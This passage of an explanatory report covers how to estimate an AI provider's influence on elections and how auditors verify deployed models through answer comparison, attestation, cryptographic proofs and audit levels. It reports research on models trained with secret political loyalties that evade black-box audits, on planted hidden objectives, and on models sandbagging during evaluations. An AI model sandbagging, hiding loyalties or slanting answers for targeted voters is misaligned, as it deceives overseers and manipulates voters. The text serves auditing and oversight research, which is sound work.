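The first and third rows both come from research on how Fox News affected the 2000 presidential election, but they differ by a factor of more than five. Prat took the highest estimate of the effect, a gain of 0.7 points in the Republican vote where Fox News was available, and asked what share of naive voters would explain it. He had no figure for the channel's attention share in 2000, so he used the 2012 figure of 16.3%. If the audience grew between those years, this calculation makes Fox News's early viewers look harder to persuade than they were. The persuasion rate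 avoids this problem because it compares the votes won with the number of people who started watching.

Other studies widen the range further. Prat notes that another Fox News study implies an effect on the margin about six times as large, while studies of American newspapers found that partisan papers had no effect on vote shares. A chatbot partly resembles both, since people read it but also converse with it. In the laboratory, conversations have had much larger immediate effects than Fox News did, though most of the effect faded within months.

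The last row of the table is the closest to a true upper limit. It comes from the version of the model in which some voters remember many items. When one source in four favours A completely, those voters choose A as long as B would otherwise have won less than two-thirds of the vote. The provider could then win over all its users, and the gap it could close depends on its reach (0.048/0.952) rather than its attention share. Winning over every user seems very unlikely in practice, but the possibility shows that 1.2 points is not a safe upper limit. If users switched at the rate that opponents did in the best laboratory conversations, the margin would change by about 2 points.

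### Worst-case and expected influence

The worst-case figure helps someone who must decide in advance how much power an owner may hold. In 2017, Rupert Murdoch's company 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky. The European Commission cleared the deal after reviewing competition in television. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also considered whether the deal would leave too few owners in control of British news, as Prat describes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*. Sky had about 6% of Britons' attention to news and Murdoch's News Corp had about 3%. Together they would have had roughly 10%, behind only the BBC and ITN. The authority recommended blocking the deal unless Fox sold Sky News, and the sale never went through.

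The authority didn't have to predict how Murdoch would use Sky News or how viewers would react. That is the main advantage of a worst-case measure, because an owner's intentions can change after a regulator approves a deal. A government choosing a chatbot for every public library could reason the same way.

The expected figure is better for judging a particular event. If a newspaper found that a provider had slanted its answers for the last two weeks of a campaign, people would want to know whether this changed the result. The worst-case figure would exaggerate the damage and could discredit a fair election. A researcher should instead estimate how many people saw the slanted answers and how many were likely to switch their votes, and give a range. Both the expected and worst-case figures assume that the provider slants its answers.

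Prat also shows how to convert a change in the margin into a chance of changing the winner. Over 50 years of American presidential elections, the gap between the two main parties averaged almost zero and had a standard deviation of 12.1 points. If gaps follow a normal distribution, the chance that an election is close enough for a provider to overturn is

2Φ(g/12.1) − 1

where g is the gap the provider can close and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The worst-case figure of 1.2 points gives about 8%, and the expected figure of 0.29 points gives about 2%. These chances apply to a provider willing to back whichever candidate is behind. For one that always favours the same party, they are half as large. They also treat the national popular vote as decisive, which it isn't in American presidential elections.

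### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The range for chatbot use comes from American surveys before the 2026 midterms, and the other ranges are guesses.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Worst-case gap, in points | Expected change in margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask chatbots | 8% | 3% to 15% | 0.5 to 2.3 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
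| Provider's share of those voters | 60% | 40% to 80% | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| Sources per user | 4 | 8 to 1 | 0.6 to 5.0 | 0.29 throughout |
| Users who switch, per 100 | 3 | 0.5 to 10 | 1.2 throughout | 0.05 to 0.96 |

The worst case depends most on how many sources people use, which surveys can measure fairly cheaply. The expected change depends most on how many users switch. Estimates of that number have the widest range, so a field experiment would narrow the estimate of the expected change more than a better count of users would.

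The inputs are probably related. People who rely on a chatbot alone may be easier to persuade than people with eight sources, so the expected figure of 0.29 should probably change with the number of sources. Use among undecided voters also matters more than overall use, and it was lower in 2026, so a provider's overall attention share may overstate its influence. Kennedy and Prat checked for this by recalculating their index for only people who placed themselves in the political centre. Most scores changed little, but News Corp's American score fell from 11.6 to 8.1 points and Murdoch's British score rose from 7.8 to 10.8.

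AI summaries in search results could raise these estimates much more. If they brought the share of voters who read a model's political answers to 40%, with the other inputs unchanged, the worst-case gap would be 6.4 points and the expected change 1.4 points. But people probably pay less attention to a summary above a list of links than to a conversation they started.

Attention shares are also easy to add across providers. The chatbot companies in the example have a combined share of 2%, so if a government could compel all of them to slant their answers, the worst-case gap would be about 2 points. Similarly, an owner who buys a rival adds the rival's share to their own.

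### What has to change for chatbots

Prat designed the index for newspapers and television channels, where everyone who follows a source gets much the same news. A chatbot's answers differ from one user to the next. An operator could slant answers only for undecided voters in close districts, and leave everyone else's alone. That would waste less effort and leave fewer people able to notice. To allow for these differences, a researcher can calculate the effect person by person:

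expected change in margin = (2/N) × Σ cᵢpᵢ

The sum is over the provider's users and N is the number of voters. For user i, cᵢ is how far the operator can slant the answers, from 0 to 1, and pᵢ is the chance that fully slanted answers would switch that person's vote from B to A. (The formula treats half as much slant as half as effective, which is a simplification.)

Multiplying average control by average effect can give a very different answer. Suppose half of a provider's users are undecided and 10 in 100 of them would switch their vote, while the other half would never switch. The undecided half use the provider's own app, which refuses most political questions, so control over their answers is only 0.1. The committed half use a deployer's product with few restrictions, where control is 0.9. Average control is 0.5 and 5 in 100 of all users would switch, so multiplying the averages gives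 2.5 in 100. The correct figure is 0.5 in 100, because the operator has the most control over people whose votes it can't change. If the two groups swapped products, the correct figure would be 4.5 in 100.

Partial control matters for the worst case too. Prat assumes that a biased owner can leave out any story that helps B and always find enough stories that help A. A chatbot provider has to work with the questions people ask, and a model may resist or misinterpret its instructions. One simple correction is to multiply the attention share by a measure of control, c:

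worst-case gap = ca/(1 − ca)

If a deployer's model refuses 90% of requests to slant an answer, c is 0.1 and the gap in the example falls from 1.2 points to 0.12. The provider could retrain the model to stop refusing, so the provider's c might be close to 1. The provider and the deployer should therefore get separate scores for the same chatbot. One way to measure c is the total variation distance between the score distributions of slanted and default answers, because it equals the smallest share of answers whose scores must have changed.

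It is also harder to say whose news a chatbot's users are reading. If ChatGPT summarises a BBC report, the BBC chose the facts in the report, and OpenAI's model determined which of them to repeat. Kennedy and Prat had a similar problem with news aggregators such as Google News, which show other companies' articles. They treated aggregators as independent sources because their owners can favour some stories by changing the ranking program. Treating chatbots the same way would credit OpenAI with all of the users' attention and the BBC with none. That may be right for a worst-case estimate of OpenAI's power, but it would underestimate the BBC's.

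The same difficulty arises when one company's product runs on another's model. If Grok Bot runs on Claude, for example, both xAI and Anthropic could slant its answers. A researcher could credit each company with the product's full attention share, as long as nobody adds the two together. Otherwise the shares would total more than 100%, and a Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated from them would make no sense.

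The Knight First Amendment Institute essay advises extreme caution in comparing attention shares across old and new platforms, because the news people see on Facebook depends partly on their own choices, partly on their connections and partly on a secret algorithm. Weighting attention by time, as the essay suggests, would be equally awkward for chatbots. By that measure, someone who watches television news for an hour and asks a chatbot about the election for five minutes gives the chatbot about 8% of their attention, but those five minutes may have been about the only question they were undecided on.

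Some of the pessimistic assumptions are more realistic for chatbots than for newspapers. Newspaper readers can compare copies, and rivals can point out a change in the editorial line. Voters who use a chatbot see only the answers it gives them, so they may well not notice a slant, let alone leave because of it. Rivals can't see those answers, so they may not respond.

The index's most important limitation is that it counts only votes in contests between two candidates. It doesn't cover a model that rejects job applicants or a provider that cuts off a hospital's access. It also leaves out slower changes in what people want or consider normal, which might affect elections years later.

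### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader measure, based on relationships between groups instead of elections. It would track how AI changes the balance of power among technology companies, governments, universities and the public. The index builds on Robert Dahl's definition of power and, for each pair of groups, A and B, would describe A's power over B along six dimensions. The examples below apply these dimensions to a provider and its users.

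| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | A model and a large audience |
| Means | Ways A can use them | Editing the system prompt |
| Scope | Actions of B that A can affect | Voting, spending, applying for jobs |
| Degree | How much A changes the probability of each action | 5 percentage points more people sign a petition |
| Cost to A | What exerting influence costs A | A few minutes of an employee's time |
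| Cost to B | What resisting costs B | Moving to another model |

The index covers most of the chain from control to dependence. It also separates the bases of power from its degree, which simpler measures often conflate. For example, a company may have more computing power than any rival yet barely change what anyone does. Because governments and technology companies have power over each other, the index would score each direction separately.

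Kim and colleagues don't specify which data should represent each dimension. They recommend leaving that to a panel of experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society, using the Delphi method. The experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, over several rounds, until the answers settle. Anonymity should make it easier for a campaigner to disagree with a famous researcher or a company executive. The organisers would recruit the first experts through their own contacts and then look for people whose views were missing.

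Kim and colleagues designed the index but did not calculate any scores. They describe their paper as a conceptual framework and an initial step towards a working measure, with data, weights and tests still to come. Nobody seems to have published any scores since.

Even a finished version of the index would probably be too coarse for measuring operators' influence. It would start with whole groups, such as the technology sector, although the panel could divide them further. A yearly report would also miss a system prompt that an employee changed on Sunday and restored on Monday. Experts would have the most trouble estimating degree, since that requires knowing what people would have done otherwise, and they could agree on a number without evidence that it is right. The index could still help track slower trends, such as whether universities are losing researchers and computing power to companies.

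### One number or several?

A single number is easy to compare and to write into law. Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to decide which mergers to examine more closely, even though it leaves out a great deal. It works partly because it combines quantities of the same kind, market shares. The media power index has a similar advantage, since everything it combines affects votes.

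In 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission created a Diversity Index that gave television a weight of 33.8%, newspapers 28.8%, radio 24.9% and the internet 12.5%, then divided each weight equally among the outlets of that type in a local market. This gave *The New York Times* the same weight as the *Staten Island Advance*. A federal appeals court rejected the index because of what it called "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies".

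A score that combined votes, delegated decisions and dependence would be open to the same objection. Take two invented providers:

| Measure | Provider P, a popular chatbot | Provider Q, a supplier to hospitals and banks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change in an election margin | 0.29 points | 0.01 points |
| Customers' decisions that a new setting would change | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Months a customer would need to replace it | 1 | 12 |

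One way to combine the rows is to give the higher provider 100 in each row and the other a proportional score. If the three rows count equally, Q scores 68 and P scores 37. If elections count for 60% and the other rows for 20% each, P scores 62 and Q scores 42. The choice of weights depends on whether someone is more worried about elections or hospitals, so no measurement can settle it, and publishing only the total would hide it.

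Multiplying the measures removes the need for weights. This works for influence on elections, because a model that nobody uses can't change votes, but it misses power that comes from dependence. A provider that never slants an answer can still force a hospital that depends on its model to accept a higher price, yet multiplying by its slant of zero would give it a score of zero.

A table of separate measures therefore looks better for operators as a whole, with a single number for elections as one row. Each row should give a range, a baseline and a date, because a figure for the provider's current model may be wrong after the next update. The estimate for the hypothetical chatbot could be written as "0.05 to 1 point expected, 1.2 points on the media power index, compared with the default model".

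The main objection to a table is that people will pick the row that suits them. A provider could advertise its small effect on elections and leave out that its customers would need a year to replace it. Regulators can limit this by deciding in advance which rows to include and what value in each would lead to an investigation. They would then question Provider Q about its customers' dependence on it, even if it had little effect on elections.

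## Checking what a deployed model is and what it can do

A regulator who relies on figures like these needs to know that they still describe the deployed model. Verification means checking, without taking the operator's word for it, that the operator stays within a declared limit.

A provider that promises restraint usually makes one or more of four claims: that it serves the model the auditors examined, that it uses the system prompt and sources it has published, that the model has no hidden loyalty, and that the model's capabilities don't exceed a stated level. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, even if a provider proved that it serves exactly the audited model, the auditors could have missed a hidden loyalty in it.

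### Is it the same model?

Outsiders can test whether a service is running the model they expect without the provider's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same questions, one from the service and one from a reference, such as a copy of the model that the auditor runs. Since a model's answers to the same question can vary, the auditor checks whether answers differ more between the two sets than within each set.

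The measure that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If k is that count for a pair of answers to the same question, then

distance = average k within the reference set + average k within the service's set − 2 × average k between the sets

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, and a mixed pair matches at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, or 6. To see whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random sets and recalculates it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance that large, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference.

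With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected compressed weights or a hidden watermark 77% of the time. It also detected further training more than half the time, even when that training was a single pass through 1,000 examples of computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. Retraining a model on one subject may therefore detectably change its answers on others.

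In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven did not match the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of Perplexity's services differed from the Llama model it claimed to offer about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI, which Gao's co-author Liang co-founded, passed every test. A failure doesn't prove bad intent, because a company may have compressed the model to save money or made a programming error. It also doesn't show in which direction the answers changed, so the auditor would still need to test for slant.

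The problem is worse with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 connections from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a test that identifies models from their answers, and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing such a test once doesn't show that a service will use the same model later.

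The method needs a reference, which is a problem for models such as Claude and GPT-6, whose weights are secret. Outsiders can only compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. A regulator could save a few hundred answers on the day of the audit and ask the same questions again every week. Checking the model's name is not enough. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a service's configuration can drift while its dated name stays the same and the provider considers it the same model.

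### Changes that affect only some conversations

An operator can also alter only some answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, studied services that secretly send a fraction of requests to another model. This is hard to detect because honest services also differ, for example in how much randomness they allow. When Mei and colleagues adjusted two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate these differences, neither could detect a service that swapped 10% of its answers, given 200 requests.

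Their own test measures how unlikely each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It then corrects for any shift that affects all the answers and counts those that are still unusually unlikely. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The table shows how often the test, using 200 requests, caught a service that falsely claimed to run the open model Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary settings.

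| Model that secretly answered some requests | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller Qwen model | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| The previous Qwen release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The previous Qwen release, from Qwen's developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The bottom row is most relevant to operator influence. A slightly slanted version of a model would probably resemble the original at least as closely as an older release does, though Mei and colleagues did not test a slanted version. Their method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

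Simple arithmetic shows how many checks an auditor would need under ideal conditions. If a change affects a share p of conversations and the auditor recognises every altered answer, the chance that n random checks all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of catching the change, this has to fall to 5%, which takes roughly 3/p checks.

| Share of conversations affected | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
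|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | About 10,000 |

The last row matches the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect.

In practice auditors need more checks, because they can rarely tell from a single answer that it was altered. The formula gives 29 checks for catching a change that affects 10% of answers, but Mei and colleagues, using 200 requests, detected the outside host's older Qwen release only 69% of the time. False alarms add to the work. If 1% of unaltered answers look suspicious, 3,000 checks for a change that affects 1 in 1,000 answers will produce about 30 false alarms and three real cases.

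The formula also assumes that the auditor could encounter the change. Anthropic aimed the Fable 5 limits at people building frontier language models, so an auditor who asked 10,000 questions about cooking would have missed them. If an operator slants answers only for accounts with years of history in a closely contested district, p is zero for a newly created test account. Running more checks from that account won't help, because the chance of missing the change, (1 − 0)ⁿ, is always 1.

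To find changes like these, auditors need other people's conversations. They can recruit volunteers, as the Princeton team did for its audit of ChatGPT's memory, but an operator may have targeted people who would never volunteer. A random sample of the provider's records could include any user, but it would expose private conversations to the auditors. They would also need some assurance that the provider had not removed records before they drew the sample.

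### Commitments, attestation and proofs

A cooperating provider can offer stronger evidence than a comparison of answers. The simplest is a cryptographic commitment, a short string that the provider calculates from the model's weights and publishes at the time of the audit. Changing a single weight would change the string, and nobody can feasibly build a second model with the same string. The commitment records which model the auditors examined without revealing its weights, but it doesn't show which model answered a particular user.

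Hardware attestation can supply that link. A specially designed chip measures the software that a machine loads at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user's device checks the signature before sending a question. If the signed software also checks the weights against the commitment, the user knows which model will answer. The chip also encrypts the data so that whoever runs the machine can't read or alter the work.

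Confidential computing now slows a well-configured system fairly little. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that such a system answers questions at 1–3% lower throughput with the protections on, while standard software loses 30–40%. Training on eight chips slowed by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on Nvidia's older H200 chips, where the slowdown is large for short questions and small batches but shrinks as they grow.

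Attestation moves trust from the provider to the chip makers, and so to any government that can compel them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 left its own memory and the direct links between chips unprotected, but the next generation fixed both gaps. Ordinary users would usually check the signature with an app from the provider, so someone else has to supply the checking program or inspect the app.

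A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without requiring trust in the hardware or revealing anything else about the model. In *NanoZK* (2026), the person checking the proof compares the commitment to the weights with the announced model's identity. The proofs take up only a few kilobytes for each layer of the model. Checking a proof takes little computation, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls producing one the bottleneck, and found that a machine's memory limits which models a provider can handle.

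Published proving times vary enormously with the method. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a model with 7 billion parameters (weights), and repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take more than a month. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reported about 131 seconds to prove the main operations on 512 tokens for a model of that size. This proof is part of a method for proving how a provider trained a model, which could eventually help show that nobody added undeclared training data.

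A lighter method is faster but gives less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals one path through it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, while producing a full proof takes 388 seconds. Each check covers only part of the computation, so it is more like a random inspection than a complete proof.

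| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | What it establishes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Nobody's, if a reference exists | Answers resemble the reference | Under $1 per audit |
| Hardware attestation | The provider's and the chip maker's | Which software a machine loaded | 1–3% of throughput if well configured |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider's | A specified model produced the answer | Minutes to weeks, on small models |
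| Lighter proof | The provider's | Part of the computation was correct | Milliseconds, plus 3.4 MB of data per proof |

Attestation is the only one of these methods that currently looks practical for every answer from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Full proofs might be useful for occasional disputes. A provider could commit to each answer as it sends it and prove a handful later, when a court or regulator asks. Cheating would be risky because the provider would not know in advance which answers it would have to prove.

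### Prompts and sources

A provider can serve the audited weights and still change the answers through the system prompt. The Grok incident of July 2025 showed that publishing the prompt does not rule this out, because the model may also receive other text.

If a model's weights are public, one way outsiders can look for extra instructions is to run their own copy with the published prompt and compare its answers with the service's. Mei and colleagues found some evidence that this would work. They tested a Qwen service that openly adds its own system prompt and flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. But they had designed the test to tolerate an ordinary default prompt, so it could miss a mild instruction. The test also shows only that something differs, so an auditor could not tell whether the extra text asked for politeness or for praise of a candidate.

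Unexplained extra tokens in a request also suggest hidden text, because a published prompt has a known number of tokens. Tapan Parikh found such a surplus in his requests to Grok. But an operator could avoid a mismatch by replacing a sentence in the published prompt with another of the same length.

Attestation could settle more of this if the measured software included the prompt, the filter rules and the list of blocked websites. Any edit would then produce a new measurement. The provider could post each measurement, with the time of the change, to a public log that it can add to but not alter. Such a log would have recorded the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, whether or not xAI knew about it. The permanent public record might also deter employees from making unauthorised changes.

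Many chatbots add the user's location or details from past conversations to the prompt, so no single published text can cover everything the model receives. The provider could instead attest to the program that inserts these additions, and auditors could read the complete text that the model received in a random sample of requests. Reading about 3,000 of these texts would give a 95% chance of finding an instruction that appears in 1 request in 1,000. Reading them is also easier than judging answers, because an instruction to favour a candidate is obvious in the prompt, while its effect on the reply may be subtle.

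Retrieved sources are harder to verify. Attestation can show that a program blocks no news site, but if the program gets its results from an outside search company, the attestation doesn't cover that company's ranking. The web also changes between the user's question and the auditor's check, so the provider would have to record the pages that each answer drew on and those that the program considered but left out. Without a record of the pages left out, an auditor could check citations but not detect omissions.

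Providers have some good reasons for secrecy. For example, criminals could use a published filter list to learn which words to avoid. With a commitment, the provider could publish the short string for a secret rule, show the rule itself only to auditors, and release the rule once it no longer matters. Anyone could then confirm that the released text was the one in force at the time.

### Hidden loyalties

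Identity tests, attestation and published prompts don't help if the audited model already had a hidden loyalty. Auditors have to find the loyalty in the model's behaviour, internal workings or training data.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams try to find it without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked, but tools that examine its internal activity could recover the objective.

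A single model is a weak basis for general conclusions, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

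With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts and needed no access to the target's internals, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the internals helped with some models but made the investigator slightly worse on others, partly because their output was noisy and misled it. Across all tools, average success depended on how the researchers had trained the target, ranging from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

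These rates overstate how useful such an audit would be in practice, since a real auditor who reported ten suspicions to a regulator, nine of them false, would be of little help. They may also understate what the tools make possible, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

Some behaviours appear only for particular people. One group of models gave nothing but praise to users who said they were Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat, because it had no reason to claim to work there. One of the prompt-writing tools exposed the pattern in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. Auditors can therefore sometimes discover whom a behaviour targets without knowing in advance, although these tests relied on a kind of access to the model that most consumer apps would not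 allow.

Lamerton and Roger trained small open models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise, a loyalty much like those that worry people who study coups. When those conditions were present, the three main models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations. The researchers then tried five ways of questioning the models and varied how much the auditors knew.

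| What the auditor knew | Share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this one | 0% |
| The politician who benefits | 0% to 17%, depending on the method and model |

The first three rows cover 3,150 answers, including those from versions trained on more diluted data. That is slightly more than the number of random checks needed to catch a 1-in-1,000 change, but none of the answers revealed the loyalty. The questions never recreated the situation in which it appeared. An automated auditing program did no better until it was given the beneficiary's identity. Even with full information, its results were hard to interpret because untrained models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal too.

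Knowing whom to suspect helps, and for a real provider the list is fairly short. It would include the owner, senior executives, the head of government and perhaps a large investor. An auditor could ask the same questions about each of them and about comparable people with no connection to the company. Lamerton and Roger tried something similar with their medium-sized model. Auditors who had been told everything got loyal answers 18% of the time for the true beneficiary and 4–8% of the time for four others. The gap is useful, but these auditors already knew what to look for.

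Access to the training data was more promising. An AI monitor that read random samples of the data picked out planted examples even when they were a small part of it, although it became less precise as that part shrank. This method depends on auditors having access to all the data. An insider who plants a loyalty is unlikely to hand over the files used to train it in, so auditors would also need records of every training run and who started it.

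Some planted behaviours may be undetectable in principle, so a clean audit should lower the estimated chance of a hidden loyalty but not reduce it to zero. How far it should fall depends on how often the same audit finds loyalties that researchers have planted. If the chance was 2% before an audit that catches half of planted loyalties and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers it to about 1% (0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98) ≈ 0.0101). With a 10% detection rate, it would fall only to 1.8%. On current evidence, controls on who can train a model probably offer more protection than questioning it afterwards.

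### Upper limits on capability

A bounded-capability claim says that a system can't do more than a stated amount of something. A provider might promise that its chatbot can't shift opinions by more than eight points in one conversation, for instance. Tests can disprove such a claim but can't prove it. A model's capability is the best result that anyone could get from it with any prompt, tools or further training, while a test measures the best result among the methods that the testers tried:

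best result found ≤ best result possible

If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 1%, but someone with a better prompt might still get it to succeed on the first attempt.

In the British persuasion experiments, adding a program that picked the most persuasive replies raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. An auditor who had tested the model alone and certified a limit of 8 points would have been wrong, even though nobody had changed the model. An update can also make a certificate out of date, as OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o would have done.

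Auditors can look for a higher bound on what the model can do by removing whatever limits it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend testing versions without safeguards. The result is closer to what the provider can do with the model, since the provider can remove refusals that still limit a deployer.

Models can also behave differently under test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise the UK's AI Security Institute ran to see whether testers would notice. One team prepared five models and made two of them perform below their ability during evaluations. Another team had 160 working hours to identify those two. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified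 two correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5.

Training was still the most useful method. Training on one correct example of a task was enough to bring out the full ability of both models that had been hiding it. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it hard to tell which models had been hiding ability. This matters less when an auditor wants an upper bound on ability, because the auditor can take the higher score in either case. Taylor and colleagues caution that real cases may be harder than theirs. Results from one team and a handful of models also can't give reliable detection rates.

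A bound is more credible if the testers report how hard they tried. A rival laboratory could try to beat a bound such as "no more than 9 points after $50,000 of further training and 1,000 prompts, tested in October". The bound also needs an expiry date and a margin for methods that nobody has thought of yet. If a provider releases the weights, the bound expires at once in practice, because anyone who downloads them can spend more than the testers did.

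Limiting a product's output may be easier than measuring its model's abilities. In the comparison with expert debaters, models lost their advantage when the researchers limited them to human speed and length. A provider could cap the length of political answers and use attested software to show that the cap was in force. Checking a line of code is much simpler for an auditor than proving that a model lacks a skill. But users would get shorter answers even to political questions that deserve long ones. The provider could also lift the cap as easily as it set it, though a public log would show when it did.

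### How much access auditors get

Most of these checks depend on what the provider lets auditors see. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, and the costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Access and length | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks, often through the public interface, relying on the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
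| 2 | Months, with internal documents and direct evidence | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Continuous access to models, staff and records over several years | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | As level 3, plus attested hardware, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

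In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice and proposed level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

Level 2 auditors check directly that the deployed model is the one that was audited. Detecting a hidden loyalty that a company's leaders wanted could require a level 4 audit. Level 3 auditors would see all major training runs, but a small run might be enough to plant a loyalty, and only level 4 aims to detect those. The audits that companies can buy today are therefore better at catching carelessness, such as xAI's revived instructions, than at catching a provider that intends to deceive its auditors.

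The scheme's list of risks covers misuse, unintended behaviour, security breaches and social harms such as addiction. A provider's deliberate political slant doesn't fit neatly under any of these, so a regulator would have to ask auditors explicitly to check for it. An auditor of operator influence is also judging the company's leaders as well as its software, so it matters who pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay from level 3 upwards. At the lower levels, a provider could still hire the least demanding auditor unless standard terms prevent it.

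Auditors with deeper access could leak a model's weights or misuse users' conversations. Brundage and colleagues suggest using secure rooms and monitored computers, and dividing the work so that no auditor sees everything. Dividing the work makes a leak less damaging, but it could also make a hidden loyalty harder to detect. One auditor might see the training records and another the suspicious answers, and the loyalty might only be apparent to someone who had seen both.

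## What arms control can and cannot teach about limiting operator influence

Arms inspectors have long had to see enough to catch cheating without learning secrets that they or their governments could misuse, and auditors of language models now face the same problem. AI researchers often take nuclear inspections as a model for checking limits on AI. The comparison is useful in places, but a plutonium treaty limits a substance that inspectors can weigh, unlike an operator's influence.

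### How nuclear inspectors catch cheats

A verified treaty usually limits something inspectors can count. Each party declares what it has and where, and inspectors check the declared sites. Since a party that cheats would leave some sites off its declaration, the others also need independent ways of observing, such as satellites and spies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of nuclear test bans, where an international network of sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The other parties have to detect a violation early enough to respond.

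The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert material from nuclear power to bombs, has quantified these requirements. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. Conversion time is how long a country with everything else ready would need to turn that material into metal parts for a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a loss.

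| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements. They choose samples large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting a loss where they want high assurance and a 20% chance where they accept less, and they usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or below. They also plan for attempts to hide a loss, such as replacing missing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. They treat a refusal to let them in as a warning sign.

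### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose an operator gains G from a violation that nobody detects. If inspectors catch it, it loses the gain and pays a penalty P. With a detection probability of p, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − p)G − pP

which is negative only if

p > G/(G + P)

Suppose a provider expected slanted answers to bring it $300 million in favourable legislation, and would lose that gain and be fined $100 million if caught. To deter it, auditors would need a better than 75% chance of catching it. With a fine of $2.7 billion, they would need a better than 10% chance. At the IAEA's lower detection level of 20%, the fine would have to be more than four times the gain. These sums are invented, and outsiders rarely know what a violation is worth to the operator. The IAEA's 2022 glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it adds that better detection is expected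 to deter more.

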